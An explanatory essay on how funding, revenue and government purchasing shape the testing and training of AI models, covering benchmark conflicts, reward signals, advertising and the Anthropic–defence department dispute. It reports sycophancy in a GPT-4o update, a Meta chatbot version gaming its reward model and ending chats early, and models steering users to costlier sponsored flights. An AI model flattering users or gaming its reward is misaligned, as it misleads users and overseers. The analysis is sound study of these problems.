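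Such a study would still have to allow for honest specialisation. A company that cares about coding will probably fund coding tests and build models that are good at coding. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing coding tests only with other coding tests. But secrecy about funding makes even this comparison difficult, because researchers first have to find out who paid for each test.

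Poorly defined benchmarks may also mislead people, even if their funder is completely independent. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which either used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure or didn't define it at all. Without a clear definition of "reasoning", for example, a sponsor has more freedom to choose a convenient meaning.

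### Testers who need the developer's permission

Some third-party testers avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees from the companies they assess. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, has relied on donations and has not charged developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits and access to models. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, started in 2023 with philanthropic grants.

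Apollo and METR still need the developers' cooperation. When Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, it could read only summaries of the model's reasoning. METR got more information for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, but it had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. A developer can influence a tester without paying it, by delaying its access to the next model or giving that access to someone else.

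METR has continued to examine the largest developers. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) notes that Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's first release since METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. (Which dangers such testers look for is a separate matter.)

Commercial testers can buy the public version of a model, but that may not be enough to evaluate it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. This happened with every task on one test, ProgramBench. The testers couldn't readily tell which model they were scoring.

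The problem persisted in November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI noted that Fable's results left out nine tasks in which another model took over. Leaving them out is a fair way to measure Fable itself, but a customer who needs those tasks done would want them counted.

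### Which remedies would help?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language conferences, does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, and propose adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form. With FrontierMath, early disclosure would have let mathematicians decide whether to write problems for OpenAI. To judge how much to trust o3's score, readers would still have needed to know who had seen the answers and which settings OpenAI had used.

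Pooling money makes a tester less dependent on any one company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes a $15 million effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a philanthropy that supports mathematics, to pay mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. OpenAI and Anthropic will have their own models' work reviewed. They compete, so a reviewer has little reason to favour one over the other, but both would benefit from reviews that made AI mathematics look good. A pool protects reviewers best if the companies have no say in who gets the money or whether the funding continues.

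Hidden questions address cheating more directly than either disclosure or pooled money, but they are hard to keep hidden. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, someone has to send the questions there. Anthropic, for instance, keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A cautious tester would regard the questions as used even if Anthropic didn't train on them. First Proof therefore writes new problems for each round and publishes everything afterwards. This takes a lot of experts' time, since grading five systems on ten problems took 30 reviewers.

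Hidden questions also need checking by people who didn't write them. In a public benchmark, outsiders can find mistakes for free. Epoch kept nearly all of FrontierMath private, which protected the problems from memorisation but let few people notice the errors. Publishing old questions once a new set is ready would be a good compromise, because outsiders could check the makers' work without spoiling the current test.

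Government evaluators could get access that a charity can only request. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could watch how a developer chose its settings and see the results it decided not to publish. The LMArena and drug trial evidence suggests that bias is most likely to arise in these choices. With public money, evaluators also wouldn't depend on a developer's fees or goodwill.

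None of the proposals is law, and a government has its own interests. The Commerce Department's job includes promoting American business, and other departments buy the models. A government evaluator might face pressure to approve a successful American company's product, or to find fault with a foreign one. Publishing the methods and letting outside researchers repeat some of the tests would make any resulting bias harder to hide.

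## How does the search for revenue shape what models are trained to do?

A good benchmark score may attract customers, but they stay only if they find the model useful or enjoy using it. Developers therefore also track how often people give an answer a thumbs-up or return the following week, and have used some of these measures in training. Meta and OpenAI have both described cases of this in detail. For the coding and office work that businesses pay for, outsiders mostly have to infer the link between revenue and training from the tests that developers and researchers choose.

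### From a customer to a reward signal

Suppose a company sells subscriptions to a chatbot, and too many subscribers cancel. The company's wish to keep them can reach the model in five steps:

1. Customer demand: subscribers want answers that are worth paying for, and leave if they don't get them.
2. Internal metric: cancellations take weeks to show up, so the company looks for something quicker that goes along with staying, such as a thumbs-up.
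3. Training tasks: the company collects requests like the ones its subscribers make.
4. Reward signal: a second model, called a reward model, learns from past thumbs-ups to predict how much people will like an answer. It then scores the chatbot's answers to the collected requests.
5. Changed behaviour: training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Thumbs-up ratings may correlate with users keeping their subscriptions without causing them to stay, and the reward model may give high scores to phrasing that popular answers happen to share. The chatbot can then earn steadily higher rewards while subscribers keep leaving.

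OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company carries out the last two steps of training. Once a model can predict text, it learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. OpenAI combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. It writes that the choice of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the model's eventual behaviour.

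The usual objective in this kind of training is:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β × D(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and J(θ) is the quantity that training raises. x is a request, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the reward for giving that answer to that request. π_θ is the model in training, which gives each possible answer a probability. E means the average over the training requests and over the answers that the model itself writes. π_ref is the starting model, and D measures how far the new model has drifted from it:

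D(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

D is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drift. Developers include this penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from, and a model that drifts too far may find strange answers that get high scores they don't deserve.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. Answer A correctly points out the flaw, but the user won't welcome it. Answer B praises the plan and is partly wrong. One signal scores correctness and another predicts the user's approval.

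| | Correctness | Approval | Reward with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Reward with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

With these scores, A wins if correctness has a weight of 0.7, but B wins if approval counts for more than half. Training can reward flattery without the company asking for it, and each signal may look reasonable when checked separately.

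The strength of the penalty, β, determines how far training moves the model from its starting point. The best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, training with the first set of weights raises A's share to 88%, and training with the second lowers it to 12%. With a stronger penalty, where β is 1, A's share would be 55% with the first set and 45% with the second.

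### Heart emojis at Meta

The best-documented case of a business metric shaping a reward comes from Meta's chatbot, whose users can react to an answer with a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the company chose hearts. The study compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. Giving hearts to a share of answers 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Thumbs-down reactions were associated with lower odds.

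People gave hearts to only about one answer in 1,000. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, including 100,000 with hearts, to predict which answers would earn one. They checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. They then trained three new versions. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on hearts differed. (Each reward applied to its own set of requests, so the weights did not add up scores for a single answer as in the business plan example.)

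| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also began to say goodbye too early, because users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

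Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. They also found that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and that it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. They relied on the separate safety reward to make up for this.

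Here the link is documented from the metric through to the model's behaviour. The three versions differed only in one weight, so that weight very probably caused the change. It is much less clear whether Meta gained anything commercially. Hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 answers, or 0.028 percentage points. Han and colleagues found a correlation between hearts and users staying, which can't show that hearts made people stay. Even if they did, that relationship would predict that the odds of staying improved by only roughly 0.02%, and the chatbot's repeated goodbyes might well drive away enough users to outweigh that gain.

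### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem that drew far more public attention. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

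The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others such as fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish the weights or test how much each change contributed, so its explanation is weaker evidence about cause than Meta's three-way comparison. But the two accounts support each other, because both companies added a signal of users' approval and got an overly agreeable model.

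Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small, random group of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. The results were good, as were those of the standard tests, although none of the standard tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the numbers over their impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

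A metric based on approval could hardly have caught the problem, because people's approval of flattery had influenced both the training and the test. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI admitted to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model that behaves badly, even if users seem to like it.

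The search for revenue may have caused this, but OpenAI does not mention subscriptions or growth in its account of the reward signal, the favourable user tests and the decision to release. A commercial motive is a reasonable inference, because a company that sells subscriptions needs people to enjoy its product. But a company with no interest in money might also want to know what its users like.

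### Companions

Meta has been more direct about the characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, write that their models "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics". They contrast these models with assistants built for useful work, which developers can test on public benchmarks.

They measured two kinds of engagement over a week. Breadth is the average share of periods in the week, such as days, in which a person used the product. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all. If five people send 20 messages each and another five send none, the depth is 20 messages, not 10.

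A model can't be trained directly on these numbers because they measure a week of behaviour rather than a single answer. Meta instead paid annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies and trained a reward model on their choices. It also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as whether someone would reply within ten minutes. Those predictions helped to select training examples, but Nie and colleagues found them too noisy to serve as the main reward.

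Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions on randomly chosen users. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The other, the twelfth version overall, reduced depth by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on requests from real users. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's mistakes. They now treat any version that wins more than 65% of such comparisons as suspicious.

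Part of the increase may have come from real improvements. Over the project, the share of instructions that the characters followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and people have good reason to spend longer with a character that does what they asked. Meta also applied safety checks throughout. But each test lasted only seven days and measured use, so it could not show whether people were glad of the extra time or whether that time replaced time with friends. Meta noticed the failure of the twelfth version because it reduced engagement, but a version that raised engagement by making lonely people dependent would have passed the same tests.

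Developers may soon need fewer live users for this kind of training. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) used 636 million recorded reactions from 2.5 million people on a Chinese-language platform to train a model that predicts how a person with a given history would respond to something new. It then used the simulated responses as a source of reward. A developer could use such a simulator to try out thousands of changes without testing them on real users, although the results would reflect whatever the original platform had encouraged people to react to.

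### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising companies had trained models to predict clicks and viewing time long before chatbots became popular. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts, critics had an obvious worry that it would train ChatGPT with similar aims. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI tried to answer this worry in advance by promising that adverts would not influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it would not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT".

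OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered adults on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive subscriptions and business accounts had no adverts. OpenAI labelled the adverts, placed them apart from the answers, and barred them from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It selected adverts based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats, and their reactions to earlier adverts.

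In May, OpenAI introduced payment per click for ChatGPT adverts (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By the end of August, adverts were earning $1 billion a year at an annual rate, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that most campaigns either paid per click or aimed for a particular outcome. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief financial officer as putting the annual rate at $3 billion just after Cyber Monday on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday period.

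Advertising revenue of $3 billion a year is still only $2.50 for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October, while a Go subscriber at the American price pays $96 a year. The average is only a rough guide, since many users see no adverts and the $3 billion rate followed a shopping holiday. Even so, OpenAI would probably lose money if adverts drove away many of the people who might subscribe.

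Payment per click gives OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations about things to buy. If an advert below an answer has a 1% chance of a click, and a click is worth $2, each such answer earns 2 cents on average. A model that gave four answers instead of two would double the income from that conversation. OpenAI's promise about time spent addresses this incentive. But the GPT-4o episode showed that OpenAI already checked patterns of use, among other measures, before releasing a model. A model can become more talkative because talkative versions keep passing that check.

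OpenAI has also built a technical barrier between adverts and answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the answer and another finds the advert. In the advertising system, a language model with its own post-training reads the conversation and suggests candidates. If revenue directly shapes any model at OpenAI, it is most likely this one, because the company says it uses the performance of past adverts to make new ones more relevant. The separation keeps an advertiser's bid out of the answer, but it can't rule out a subtler influence on how OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* points out that users can't check for this influence because they have no access to the training process.

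Promises about advertising can also change. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an advert. The promise that adverts won't influence ChatGPT's answers is less useful to someone who is now talking to a seller's agent.

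Other companies have made different choices about advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their official policies as of May. Google includes adverts by default in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, while Anthropic says its chatbot Claude will stay free of adverts and paid product placement. US Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026).

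A company can make a model sell by giving it instructions, without retraining it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which Wu and colleagues gave 23 leading models an instruction that gently favoured a sponsored flight. Most of the models recommended it, though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. Training had made them good at following instructions from whoever runs the service, an ability businesses want for many legitimate reasons. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that users of twelve models could counter the sponsored recommendations by briefly asking for the options in a table.

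The best argument for adverts is that they pay for a better free product. *Monetizing Intelligence* examines this argument with an economic model of a company that offers several tiers of service. If answer quality were fixed, limiting adverts would improve what users get. But adverts also help to fund that quality, so a tighter limit gives the company less reason to invest in the cheaper tiers. Which effect is larger depends on how much the adverts spoil the answers. These results are theoretical and don't come from measurements of real chatbots.

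### Coding and office work

Businesses pay for finished work, which affects training in a different way. A programming exercise makes a good training environment, which is a simulated task where a model can practise and be graded automatically. The model writes code, the computer runs tests on it, and the reward is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, so nobody has to read the answer.

Most office work has no such grader. Meta's training on hearts took about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 1.28 million examples. An expert who spent an hour grading each one would need about 640 years of full-time work. A developer who wants to train a model to write legal briefs therefore has to find a cheaper substitute, such as a grading model that imitates lawyers. Developers can build tasks and graders or buy them, as they already buy training data from companies such as Scale AI. They rarely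 publish what they buy or how much they pay, so it is hard to tell how closely their purchases follow their customers' spending.

Revenue figures don't settle the question either. OpenAI lists its sources of income as consumer subscriptions, business products, fees from companies whose software uses its models, and advertising, and none of these categories separates coding from other work.

Public benchmarks offer indirect evidence. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with a US government database of occupations. They used a language model to match each task to relevant jobs and skills, and people who checked a sample agreed with about nine in ten of its decisions. The tasks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of American jobs.

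| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Managers and lawyers are well paid and do most of their work on computers, so a company that cared only about the value of the work would presumably test models on more of it. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers chose tasks mainly for convenience, favoring work with clear instructions and easily checked answers. Coding comes first partly because a computer can mark it. Their evidence is limited because academics wrote many of the 43 benchmarks, and developers' private training may cover more law and management than the public tests do. Software companies will also pay for coding skill, so convenience and revenue both favor training models to code.

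OpenAI tried to start from economic value instead. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first picked the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each, it looked for the five occupations with the largest total wages among those whose work was at least 60% digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers and accountants, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each of which typically took an expert seven hours.

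OpenAI's choice of occupations is the clearest published case of a developer using wages to decide what to test. OpenAI says it wants to learn how AI might affect the economy before the effects show up in employment figures. The same list would also be useful for finding the largest markets to sell to. Wang and colleagues found that no benchmark in their collection covered more fields of work than OpenAI's, so commercial interest may have led to broader testing here than academic convenience did elsewhere.

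Other experts graded the results by comparing a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. In the results OpenAI published, the best model of those tested in 2025 was a rival's, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of cases. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another.

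GDPval's requests, reference files, expert answers and automatic grader are most of what a training environment needs. Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval as a test and do not say that OpenAI trained models on it, but they suggest that training could make models more thorough. When they instructed GPT-5 to check its work and made some other changes to the set-up, its win rate rose by five percentage points, and the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

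GDPval left out much of what makes office work difficult. Each task came with complete instructions, and the model had one attempt, without colleagues to consult or a client who changed their mind. Wang and colleagues noticed a similar gap across all the benchmarks, which largely ignored dealing with other people, although most jobs require it. A model trained only on such tasks could become excellent at writing reports while remaining poor at finding out what the client wants.

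### Do paying customers reward honesty?

There is a good argument that they do. A business that buys AI for real work loses money when the work is wrong, and flattery is no compensation. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model first and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. Suppose the task takes the expert seven hours, checking the model's attempt takes one, and p is the chance that the attempt is acceptable. The expected time is then:

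hours = 1 + (1 − p) × 7

A model that succeeds half the time cuts the job from 7 hours to 4.5, and one that succeeds 90% of the time cuts it to 1.7. Mistakes that the expert misses waste even more time. If 5% of attempts contain one, and each later takes 40 hours to fix, the average time per task rises from 1.7 hours to 3.7. A customer in this position should gladly pay extra for a model that flags uncertain answers.

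Companies act as if some customers think this way. OpenAI keeps adverts out of its business accounts, and Anthropic presents the absence of adverts as a reason to trust Claude. These policies show what the companies expect customers to value, but not that a more honest model keeps more customers. A developer could test that by giving randomly chosen businesses a more candid version and comparing their renewal rate with that of the other businesses.

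Some of the evidence points the other way. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval, helped particularly by its layout and slide design, although GPT-5 was more accurate. Appearance counted for a lot even though the graders were experienced professionals who had more than an hour for each comparison. Real clients care about appearance too, but a model rewarded on such judgments would learn to improve the look of its work as well as its accuracy. Charging for subscriptions doesn't necessarily stop a company from pursuing engagement either, since Netflix had no adverts when it began to judge its recommendations partly by viewing time.

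The argument works best where customers discover mistakes quickly. A programmer usually finds out within minutes that code doesn't run, and can switch to another model the same day. A company that relies on an overoptimistic sales forecast may not find out for a year, and by then it may have renewed its contract.

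## What do governments require of the models they buy?

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, as a company can, but it can also write rules for every agency's purchases and, in extreme cases, try to stop other organisations from dealing with the supplier. Since 2025 the US government has asked suppliers of language models for evidence of political neutrality, and has tried to ban Anthropic for refusing to allow two military uses of its Claude models. Demands like these have changed contracts, and agencies already use special versions of some models. There is much less evidence that the demands have changed the models everyone else uses.

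### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, the US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to help build AI agents for military, intelligence and office work. According to Bowden (2025), the contracts ran for two years.

The announcement mentioned no shared test or target score, unlike DARPA's contests. The department was mainly adapting products that other customers had already paid for. Bowne's *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), a thesis based on surveys and interviews with AI firms, reports that most of the money for AI comes from commercial industry and goes to civilian uses. The firms still found the department an attractive customer, despite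 its cumbersome purchasing rules. They preferred flexible, negotiable contracts, but the department did not offer Anthropic one a few months after the announcement.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 national security staff had their own version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Claude Gov's terms were already looser than the public ones. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On the public version, Anthropic's safeguards can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful use. On Claude Gov they only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, so Anthropic had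 no technical way to enforce the two bans or check whether the department obeyed them.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered similar wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Hegseth said that otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

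Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the defence department and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be catastrophic. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. As models improve, the reliability argument could stop applying, while the surveillance argument could become stronger.

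The department's best argument was about who should decide. The America First Policy Institute made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objecting to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" after its product had become part of military systems. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that in a December meeting, for example, Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Few commanders would want to depend on such a call during an operation.

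That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but the department went further and called Anthropic a security threat. Michael warned in a memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

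### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law on sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Judge blocked the government's actions, 26 March | Court refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
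| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 2–1, 25 September |
| Next step | – | Anthropic asked for a rehearing, 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as their only justification. She also wrote that the department was free to choose whichever supplier it liked.

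The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a national security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable". The models the department kept are just as unpredictable. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

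Together, the rulings reject the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors but let the department exclude Claude from its own supply chain. The Washington case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because, in three major cases since 2018, the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. In July, Congress was also considering a defence bill that would stop the department from using one of the two laws against an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

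### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. It said publicly that it had accepted use for all lawful purposes, but that the agreement still ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and have its own security-cleared staff involved. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". Axios reported the same week that xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work.

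OpenAI's approach could give it more practical control than Anthropic had, because a safeguard can block a request that a contract can only forbid. But it works only if the customer lets the supplier keep the safeguard. On 6 March the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, circulated a draft clause that would have made safeguards harder to keep. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) quotes the clause's requirement that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analysis because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. To comply, a supplier might have had to change both its terms and how its model behaved.

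The GSA revised the draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version no longer demands a licence for any lawful government purpose, and gives suppliers a chance to fix problems before losing a contract. The clause was still a proposal in July, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

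### What a supplier must show about neutrality

The government's other main demand concerns the models' answers. On 23 July 2025, nine days after the defence contracts, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which requires the language models that agencies buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's own example is not neutral, since it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "destructive" ideologies.

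In December, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Vought runs the White House budget office. Every supplier of a language model must provide:

- its policy on acceptable uses
- a model card, system card or data card, summarising training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

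An agency that wants more information can ask for the hidden instructions that guide the model's answers, the kinds of output its filters block, and the results and methods of any tests for bias. It can also ask whether the supplier changed the model to comply with another country's rules. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. National security systems are exempt, though he encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them too.

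Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) was instructing its buyers by May. A supplier that refuses to fix a violation can lose its contract. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) explains that the supplier may also have to pay for removing its model under the order. Vought's guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

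But the guidance requires no particular test and sets no passing score. A developer can design its own test, grade its own model and submit the result. Hickok (2026) criticises this reliance on self-evaluation and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The lack of a passing score does have an advantage, though, because officials who set one would have great power over what counts as a neutral answer.

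### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure even-handedness

Both companies published tests between the order and the guidance. OpenAI's, which it described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), has about 500 questions on 100 topics. The questions on each topic range from a loaded liberal wording, through a neutral one, to a loaded conservative one. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults:

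- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias, though that figure is low partly because most people ask about other things.

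Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) compares answers in pairs. A tester might ask for one essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another in favour of looser ones. If one essay is detailed and the other is short and full of warnings, the pair fails. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with a Claude model as the main judge.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
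| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic's own models did not rank first, which makes the results more believable, though GPT-5 does worse in Anthropic's results than in OpenAI's account. The two companies' tests also measure different things. A paired comparison might count a model as even-handed if it refused both essays equally firmly, so Anthropic reports refusals separately.

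Neither test measures truth very well, although truth-seeking is the order's other principle. Suppose one user asks for proof that a past election was stolen, and another asks for proof that it wasn't. If the evidence is heavily on one side, two equally persuasive answers would be balanced but misleading.

The order may have encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their measurements, or to do so sooner, without changing how they trained their models. The timing fits the idea that the order prompted this work, since OpenAI published less than three months after it and Anthropic less than four. But OpenAI's public rules for its models already required them to take an objective point of view in February 2025, five months before the order. Both companies also had commercial reasons to avoid annoying half of their American users.

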